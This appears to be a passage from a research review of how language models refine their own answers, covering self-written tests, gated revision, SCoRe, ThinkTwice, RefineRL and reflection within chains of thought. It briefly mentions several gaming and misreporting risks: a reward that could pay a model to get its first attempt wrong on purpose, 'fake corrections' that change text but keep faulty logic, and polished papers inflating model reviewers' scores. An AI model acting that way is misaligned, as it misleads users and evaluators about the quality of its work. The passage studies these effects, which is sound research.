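Tests are much less useful if the model writes them itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that such tests tend to share the code's errors. If a model thinks a leap year comes every four years without exception, its program and its tests will both wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that in Reflexion, the tests the model wrote for one set of Python problems had a false-positive rate of 16.3%, where a false positive is a wrong program that passes the tests.

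Feedback also improves only what it measures. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a loop that made five open models' programs more secure by giving the models the flaws a detector found. Security loops of this kind ran no functional tests, so they don't show whether the more secure programs still worked. Refinement without any measurement can even work against its goal, as when a Self-Refine prompt meant to improve efficiency made CodeLlama-70B's programs slower.

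Other tools can serve the same purpose as the tests. In CRITIC (Gou et al., 2023), a model sends parts of its answer to a tool such as a search engine or code interpreter, writes a critique based on the result, and then revises the answer. Search is most useful for supplying missing facts, though the model still has to search for the right thing and rely on a good source.

### Open-ended writing

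Self-refinement's original gains were mostly on open-ended tasks. Writing should suit it because an essay can improve in one paragraph while the rest stays the same, whereas one bad change can make a correct maths answer wrong. Many faults of style are also visible in the text itself, so a model can notice a clumsy sentence without new facts. Refinement also doesn't have to compete with voting on open-ended tasks.

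In RefineBench, unaided gains were clearest in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. But GPT-5 did poorly in law and better in maths and statistics, so essay-like tasks such as law don't suit every model.

*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined which qualities of a text refinement improves. Nine models translated literary texts in seven language pairs and refined them up to four times. The most reliable method was to translate a whole document, then revise it sentence by sentence with the full text in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the translations from 0 to 100 by the number and severity of their errors. After four rounds, all nine models' scores had risen, by 1.9 to 7.0 points.

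The instructions in the prompt made a large difference to DeepSeek-V3's scores, as the table shows. The overall score isn't an average of the others.

| Refinement prompt | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce a better translation | +3.6 | −0.2 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Write a critique, then revise | +3.5 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Fix errors of accuracy | +2.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
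| Improve the text without seeing the original | −0.8 | −3.8 | +2.0 | +0.9 |

Writing a critique first didn't help. The plain request to improve the translation did slightly better with less text. Nearly all of its gain was in fluency, and accuracy hardly changed. In the last row, the model improved fluency almost as much without seeing the original, so much of the benefit comes from polishing the target language. But it also drifted from the original meaning, despite being instructed not to.

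Human raters likewise preferred the refined version for fluency in 98% of comparisons, but their preferences on faithfulness to the original were much more mixed. The Yoruba translations that Xu and colleagues studied also became more fluent without becoming more faithful. Tan and colleagues conclude that refinement moves a text towards what the model would normally write, instead of finding and repairing particular errors.

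Smoother prose improves a novel or a letter, but it becomes a problem when the judge can't distinguish better writing from better content. *LLM-REVal* (2025) had a model polish research papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content, including the results. With 40% polishing, the average score from model reviewers rose from 5.69 to 5.94, enough to turn some rejections into acceptances. A refinement loop that relies on such a reviewer would count the same change as progress.

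*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found that repeated rewriting without a judge made answers longer but not consistently better. When the loop accepted only rewrites that a judge preferred, the fourth rewrite beat the original in every comparison. If a similar judge also made those comparisons, though, the result follows largely from the acceptance rule. Human raters, or a factual check that style can't affect, would give stronger evidence.

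### Revising only some answers

Without outside feedback, another option is to revise only the answers that seem likely to benefit, which is a form of gating. Zhang tested this with 29 open models on GSM8K, yes-or-no questions about short passages (BoolQ), and questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause).

The gate is a small classifier that predicts, from the first answer alone, whether revision will help. It uses several kinds of signal:

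- **Confidence**, such as the probability of each token and the gap between "yes" and "no".
- **Format**, such as whether the scoring program can find a final answer.
- **Length**, including whether the prompt or the reply was cut off.
- **Consistency**, meaning whether the written answer matches the one to which the model gives the highest probability.

The gate must be trained on questions with known answers, but the language model needs no training. Because the gate decides whether to revise before the model writes a revision, it saves the tokens of every revision it skips. A rule that compares the original and revised answers can't save those tokens, because the model has to write both answers first.

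Predicting whether a revision will help is harder than detecting an error. A model may have low confidence in an answer and still get it wrong the second time, and revising it then wastes tokens. The gate therefore has to allow revisions that correct wrong answers and block those that make correct answers wrong. The change in accuracy from the first answers is the number of corrections it allows minus the number of new errors it allows, divided by the number of questions.

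We can split a gain into the effects of revision and selection. Revision accounts for the change in score from the first answers to revising every answer, and selection accounts for the change from there to using the gate.

| Model and question set | First answer | Revise all | Gate | Effect of revision | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 | +25.5 | +0.6 |
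| GPT-OSS-20B, BoolQ | 82.5 | 84.1 | 85.1 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 | −8.5 | +13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7 | 40.4 | 80.5 | −41.2 | +40.1 |
| DeepSeek-trained Qwen 7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 | +11.2 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 | +27.6 | −27.6 |

Revision supplied almost all of Llama's 26-point gain, so comparing the gated answers only with the first answers would overstate the gate's contribution. The strongest evidence for gating comes from Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, where the gate allowed 276 repairs and 106 harmful changes, turning an 8.5-point loss into a 5.2-point gain.

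Selecting which answers to revise can also have a large effect only because revising every answer does so much harm. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's gate avoided nearly all of a 41-point loss but still finished below the first answers, so keeping those answers would have scored higher and used less compute. Qwen3-Coder-30B's gate, by contrast, missed all of a 28-point gain from revision.

The median gain over the first answers was only 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.3 on Corr2Cause and 0.1 on GSM8K. The gate beat both keeping all the first answers and revising all of them in 19 of 25 runs on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause.

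Simple gates that used only confidence had median gains of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0 points on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause. Those that used only format signals had gains of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1. The runs covered different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that some gates were mostly detecting unreadable answers. A stricter answer format might have fixed those answers with less compute.

For each pairing of a model and a question set, Zhang also let a selector choose whether to keep every first answer, revise every answer or use the gate. It chose the gate for 24 of the 28 models on BoolQ, but only 11 of 28 on GSM8K and 15 of 26 on Corr2Cause. In 10 of the 82 pairings, the chosen policy scored lower than the first answers. The median reduction in revision tokens was 56.5% on BoolQ, 30% on GSM8K and 2% on Corr2Cause.

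Zhang calls these results exploratory because some records don't show that the questions used to tune a gate were separate from those used to test it. Any overlap would make gating look better than it is. Many first answers on GSM8K were also implausibly poor. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7%, although Yang and colleagues measured 91.9% for the same model size on the same questions. Zhang also didn't compare gated revision with a vote using the same number of tokens. A vote needs no labelled examples, so a gate would have to beat it clearly to be worth training.

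## Training models to correct themselves

Nearly all the loops described so far, gated or not, rely on prompts alone. The models have had little or no training in revision, which could explain the poor results better than a weakness in refinement would. If so, training should raise the repair rate, lower the damage rate, or both. But training can also improve first answers, which take less compute, so trained refinement has to beat a single answer from an equally well-trained model.

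### Why examples of corrections were not enough

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried showing a model examples of good corrections. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved problems from MATH with a chain of thought, then received an instruction to correct any error and wrote a second solution. The researchers fine-tuned the model on two kinds of example, which means they trained it to reproduce the example text:

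- **Successful revisions.** They kept only the cases in which the model had turned a wrong solution into a right one.
- **Constructed pairs.** They put a wrong solution next to a right one for the same problem, although the model had never revised one into the other.

They also made a larger version of each set by adding pairs in which both solutions were right. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from their results on 500 test problems. SCoRe, in the last row, is the method they later developed.

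| Training | Accuracy before and after revision | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 → 41.4 | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| None, with Self-Refine prompts | 52.8 → 51.8 | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 → 41.2 | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful revisions, plus right pairs | 53.6 → 54.0 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Constructed pairs | 52.4 → 54.2 | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Constructed pairs, plus right pairs | 55.0 → 55.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
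| SCoRe | 60.0 → 64.4 | 14.5% | 2.3% |

When asked to revise its work, the untrained model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. The wording of the instruction probably contributed, since it began "There might be an error in the solution above", and the same model changed only 8% with Self-Refine prompts. Training on successful revisions made the model spoil more right answers. Every example in that set corrected a wrong answer, so none showed the model when to leave an answer alone. Adding pairs in which both answers were right fixed this, but it also made the model less likely to correct wrong answers. In the most extreme case, revision neither corrected nor spoiled any answers.

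Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. First, the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. As training on constructed pairs went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, the model learns to write a good first solution and then barely edits it, which they call behaviour collapse.

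### Rewarding the change between two attempts

Reinforcement learning deals with the first cause because the model trains on its own current mistakes. The model writes solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, behaviour still collapsed. Accuracy rose on both attempts, and the gap between them didn't grow. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by repairing a wrong first attempt or by getting the first attempt right and repeating it.

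SCoRe makes the second strategy less attractive in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for its second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can't raise its score by writing better first attempts, so it has to learn to improve on them.
2. Both attempts earn a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The second attempt also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and α is a positive constant.

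With α = 2, for example, the total is 3 for a wrong attempt followed by a right one, 2 for two right attempts, 0 for two wrong ones and −1 for a right attempt followed by a wrong one. A model could in principle raise its total by learning to get its first attempt wrong and then correct it. That doesn't seem to have happened, because first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

The model trained with SCoRe corrected 29 of the 500 answers when revising and made 7 correct ones wrong, a split too uneven to be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe raised accuracy after revision by 23.0 points, but the baseline was the untrained model's revised answers, which were very inaccurate. The trained model's revised answers were 11.8 points more accurate than the untrained model's first answers, and 7.4 of those points were already present in the trained model's first answers.

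The most useful baseline is a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on single attempts only. Its score fell from 61.8% on the first answer to 59.4% after revision, so learning to solve problems did not teach it to revise its answers. SCoRe's score after two attempts was 2.6 points, or 13 problems, higher than that model's score after one.

In programming, the gain came entirely from revision. Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe solved 52.4% of HumanEval on its first attempt, slightly less than before training, but 64.6% after revising. A version trained on constructed pairs repaired another model's programs nearly as well as the SCoRe version, but its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own. A test that uses only another model's mistakes can overstate how well a model corrects itself.

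Kumar and colleagues also compared SCoRe with voting on MATH, allowing 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. This is good evidence that trained revision can be worth the compute it uses, although the 32-solution limit doesn't count the compute for reading the drafts.

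### Revising in sequence after training on wrong drafts

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) used simpler training and dealt with the resulting errors afterwards. To build the training examples, the researchers sampled 64 separate answers per question and put up to four wrong ones before a right one. They favoured wrong answers whose text was close to the right one, so that the model would learn to edit its earlier answers instead of ignoring them.

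Since every earlier answer in the training examples was wrong, the model never learned to keep a right one. In practice, its revisions turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. The researchers therefore chose the final answer by a vote over the whole sequence, or with a verifier (a separate model trained to score solutions), rather than relying on the last revision. With either method, answers written in sequence narrowly beat the same number of separate answers.

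The best use of the budget depended on the question's difficulty. With 128 answers per question, the model did best on easier questions when it wrote all the answers in one sequence, and on harder questions when it wrote several shorter sequences in parallel. The researchers suggest that revision makes local repairs to an answer that is already on the right track, while separate attempts explore different approaches. By choosing the mix of revisions and separate attempts according to difficulty, they could beat separate sampling with as few as a quarter of the answers, such as 64 instead of 256.

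Revision worked best on easy questions, even though a model has the most right answers to lose there. Earlier answers still count in the selection step, so revising a right answer into a wrong one loses only one vote, which explains much of this result. The comparison somewhat favours revision, because the separate answers came from the model trained to revise, which may not be the best model for answering from scratch, and the compute budget didn't include reading up to four earlier answers.

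### Training a model to solve and refine

*ThinkTwice* trains both skills with the same reward. It builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, here eight. Each solution's reward r_i is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training depends on how it compares with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.

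If two of the eight solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution gets about 1.7 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets about −0.6 and becomes less likely. If all eight are wrong, every solution gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem.

ThinkTwice adds a second step that picks one of the eight solutions at random, shows it to the model with a general instruction to review it, and samples eight refined versions. The model isn't told whether the draft was right, and it earns the same reward for a right final answer. A problem that was too hard from scratch may become solvable from a promising draft, so the second step can provide a training signal where the first gave none.

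The researchers trained two small models on 7,500 MATH problems and tested them on five sets of maths problems. The scores below are pass@4, the estimated chance that at least one of four solutions is right, averaged over the five sets. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO.

| Model and training | First answers | Refined answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 56.0 | 64.1 | +8.1 |
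| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 62.2 | 67.4 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 64.5 | 69.0 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ThinkTwice | 65.6 | 71.9 | +6.3 |
| OLMo3-7B, no further training | 58.7 | 63.4 | +4.7 |
| OLMo3-7B, GRPO | 62.5 | 66.1 | +3.6 |
| OLMo3-7B, DAPO | 62.1 | 66.7 | +4.6 |
| OLMo3-7B, ThinkTwice | 64.2 | 69.4 | +5.1 |

ThinkTwice had the highest average in every comparison. With Qwen3-4B, it led GRPO by 3.4 points on first answers and 4.5 on refined ones. With OLMo3-7B, it led by 1.8 and 3.3 points. For both models, more than half of the lead on refined answers was already present in the first answers.

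Refinement also helped the untrained models, which appears to conflict with many of the earlier results. A likely reason is that each reply was limited to 3,000 tokens, and some of the printed drafts never reach a final answer. In one, the model is calculating the area of an octagon, changes its formula and stops without a result. The refined version keeps the same coordinates and finishes the calculation. On AIME problems, refinement raised the untrained Qwen model's score by 16.1 points and the ThinkTwice model's by 16.3, so the extra tokens a second reply allows may account for much of that gain.

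Some refinements did repair reasoning. One problem requires simplifying a long product that depends on n. In the draft, the model found a useful factorisation but then just tried small values of n and gave 85, the result for n = 3. In the refined version, it kept the factorisation, noticed that neighbouring terms cancel and reached the general formula, 8n² + 4n + 1.

Other evidence also suggests that training improved refinement itself. On the training problems, ThinkTwice's damage rate fell to nearly zero, while GRPO's was more than five times as high. When several models refined the same drafts, the one trained with ThinkTwice scored highest, whichever model had written the drafts. But a model that is better at solving problems could also score highest by ignoring the draft and solving the problem again, so this test doesn't measure revision alone.

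Training with refinement took 3% longer than GRPO for the same number of steps, but it reached its best result 16% sooner. Refining still takes a second call per solution, so four refined solutions take eight calls, and *ThinkTwice* doesn't directly compare them with eight fresh ones. Pass@4 also counts a problem as solved if any of the four answers is right, without requiring anyone to identify it, so these scores aren't the accuracy a user would get.

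### Training on failed and doubtful programs

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, trained small reasoning models for competitive programming, where each problem has a few public tests and many hidden ones. Passing the public tests doesn't guarantee that a program is right, so their loop continues after a pass:

1. The model writes a program, and the computer runs it on the public tests.
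2. If a test fails, the next prompt includes the program, the failed test and the kind of error.
3. If every test passes, the next prompt tells the model to check the program again for hidden mistakes.
4. After four failures in a row, the model starts again without the old program.
5. The loop stops after eight passes in a row or 16 calls, and the last program is the final answer.

The training set combined about 4,500 problems with about 4,200 prompts that contained the model's own earlier programs and either an error report or a request to check again. The reward is (k/n)², where n is the number of tests and k is how many the program passes before its first failure. With ten tests, a program that first fails the sixth earns 0.25, and one that fails only the last earns 0.81. Even a hard problem can therefore provide some training signal, but most of the reward comes from the later tests.

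The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen3-4B-2507 solved on two versions of LiveCodeBench. Standard training used the same reward but only the original problems.

| Training | v5, one attempt | v5, loop | v6, one attempt | v6, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 62.1 |
| Standard | 67.0 | 72.9 | 58.0 | 63.8 |
| With refinement prompts | 70.4 | 76.0 | 61.6 | 67.8 |

Compared with standard training, the refinement prompts improved single attempts (by 3.5 and 3.6 points) about as much as the loop (by 3.1 and 4.0). After training, the model solved nearly as many problems in one attempt as it previously had with the whole loop.

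Those single attempts didn't all use the same amount of compute. Within the loop, the average reply grew from about 10,300 tokens to 17,600, and the researchers suggest that the longer reasoning explains much of the improvement. The refinement prompts also nearly doubled the amount of training data, so some of the lead over standard training may come simply from having more examples.

The loop scored higher than sampling 16 separate programs and picking one at random from those that passed the public tests. Sampling solved 74.1% of v5 and 64.1% of v6, and the loop beat it by 1.9 and 3.7 points with an average of only about nine rounds. The loop also beat a version of Reflexion that stopped once the public tests passed, and turning off the extra checks lowered the loop's score considerably. The damage rate was only 0.5% per round. This is one of the stronger results for refinement, although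 a better way of choosing among the 16 programs might narrow the gap.

Since failed tests are external feedback, the programming results don't show how well the models correct themselves without help. Fu and colleagues also ran the loop on AIME problems, where they only asked the model to check again. The trained version of the older Qwen3-4B was no better on first answers than the untrained one, scoring 71.7% on AIME 2024 while the untrained one scored 72.7%. The loop raised the trained model's score to 79.0%, with similar gains on the 2025 and 2026 problems. That looks like real self-correction, but the main results don't compare the loop with a vote over the same number of separate answers, which also tends to help a lot on such problems.

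### Checking within a single chain of thought

Reasoning models can check and revise their work within a single reply, so some of their advantage over older models could come from refinement inside the chain of thought.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much this internal refinement contributes. They collected 3,427 replies from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. Another language model marked every point where a reply reached a possible final answer. People who checked a sample of these marks judged 94% correct. The researchers counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

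More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases less than 2% changed it from wrong to right. Reflection took between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would seem more useful.

These figures don't cover all the checking in a chain, because Kang and colleagues count catching a bad step before reaching any answer as ordinary reasoning. Their results show that models rarely overturn a finished answer, which is close to what a separate refinement loop would require them to do. They provide less evidence on whether checking individual steps helps a model get the first answer right.

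Training on reflections can help even though the reflections rarely change the answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on reasoning cut off after one to six possible answers. All the training sets had the same number of tokens, so the sets with more reflection covered fewer questions. Models trained on reasoning with six possible answers scored an average of 4.1 points higher than those trained with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.8 points of this gain and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues think the longer examples teach the model to solve problems better by showing several routes to the same answer.

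They also tried stopping the reasoning early, once a few plausible answers had appeared. This cut token use by 24.5% and accuracy by up to 2.9%. That loss is small, but it is about as large as the gain from reflection.

Reflection may also get worse after a model's first solution. *FoE* (2026) found that it became less frequent, less complete and shallower. When the researchers inserted a message that there was an error, the model often refused to correct later solutions or made what they call a "fake correction", editing the text but continuing with the same faulty logic.

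### What "Wait" signals

Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they check a step. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word through the training of open models and found that it usually comes from the training text, although many people treat it as a sign that reinforcement learning has taught a model to reconsider. In 17 of 18 cases where reinforcement learning started from a model that didn't use the word, the trained model still almost never used it. The median gain in accuracy across the 18 was 42.9 points, so a model can improve a lot without it. In OLMo-3, the word became common before any reinforcement learning, during a stage of training on text that included worked reasoning.

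Reinforcement learning then made OLMo-3 use "Wait" about two and a half times as often. To find out what the word signalled, Kou and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a correct solution, or the same text with one arithmetic error inserted. They recorded whether it wrote "Wait" within the next two sentences.

| | After an error (hit) | After correct steps (false alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
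| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

Signal detection theory separates how well an alarm distinguishes errors from how easily it goes off. If z converts a rate into its position on a standard normal curve, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A higher d′ means that "Wait" distinguishes errors better, and a lower c means that it appears more readily. After training, d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29 and c fell from 0.46 to 0.01, so "Wait" became a more sensitive signal of error but also appeared more often when nothing was wrong.

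Because most steps in a solution are correct, false alarms can still outnumber hits. If one step in ten contained an error, then out of 1,000 steps the trained model would write "Wait" after about 74 of the 100 wrong ones and 229 of the 900 right ones. About three out of four uses of "Wait" would follow a correct step, which would help explain why so many reflections only confirm an answer.

The test was limited to planted arithmetic errors, and it recorded whether the model wrote the word, not whether it fixed the mistake. The change also depends on the training method. When OLMo-3 was first trained on worked reasoning and preference data, reinforcement learning hardly changed the alarm. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to use "Wait" and then trained it with GRPO. The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

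### What a separate loop adds to a reasoning model

If a reasoning model has already checked its answer, an outside loop may find few remaining errors. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* with two recent models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B. In one round of Self-Refine, the model criticised its answer, then either kept it unchanged or rewrote it. Costs are average US dollars per task.

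| Model and task | One answer | After Self-Refine | Cost of one answer | Cost with Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, maths | 46 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 0.051 | 0.096 |
| Qwen, maths | 31 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 0.048 | 0.059 |
| DeepSeek, programming | 99 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Qwen, programming | 76 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 0.019 | 0.025 |

The models started with 68 wrong answers. Revision corrected two of them and made two right answers wrong. One of the corrected answers had been an empty reply. One of the right answers was lost because a critique reached its length limit and the loop then submitted nothing. Excluding these two cases, revision repaired one finished answer and spoiled one. It did much less damage than in many older experiments, perhaps because the model could leave an answer unchanged, but it also made hardly any repairs.

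Other ways to spend the money scored higher on maths. A vote over three DeepSeek answers got 50 of the 60 problems right for $0.144 each. One answer from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 57 right for $0.103, only slightly more than DeepSeek cost with Self-Refine. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so voting's two-problem lead over Self-Refine could easily be chance, but the stronger model's lead is much larger.

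Frequent self-review lowered performance in tasks where the model acts as an agent. When DeepSeek reviewed its progress after every two steps while using simulated apps, its successes fell from 78 to 55 out of 160. This differs from the usual refinement loop because the agent can't undo an action that has already changed something in the app.

The earlier *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) also found that, for the same number of generated tokens, separate attempts were much more likely than repeated revision to include a correct solution. This held for both QwQ and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Revision helped the second model only up to about 10,000 tokens.

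The programming results seem to conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, whose models also reasoned at length and still gained about six points from a loop. One difference is when the models could run their code. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model could try its program on the public examples before giving its first answer, so the loop provided no new test results. Fu and colleagues' models got those results only inside the loop and had up to 16 calls in which to use them.
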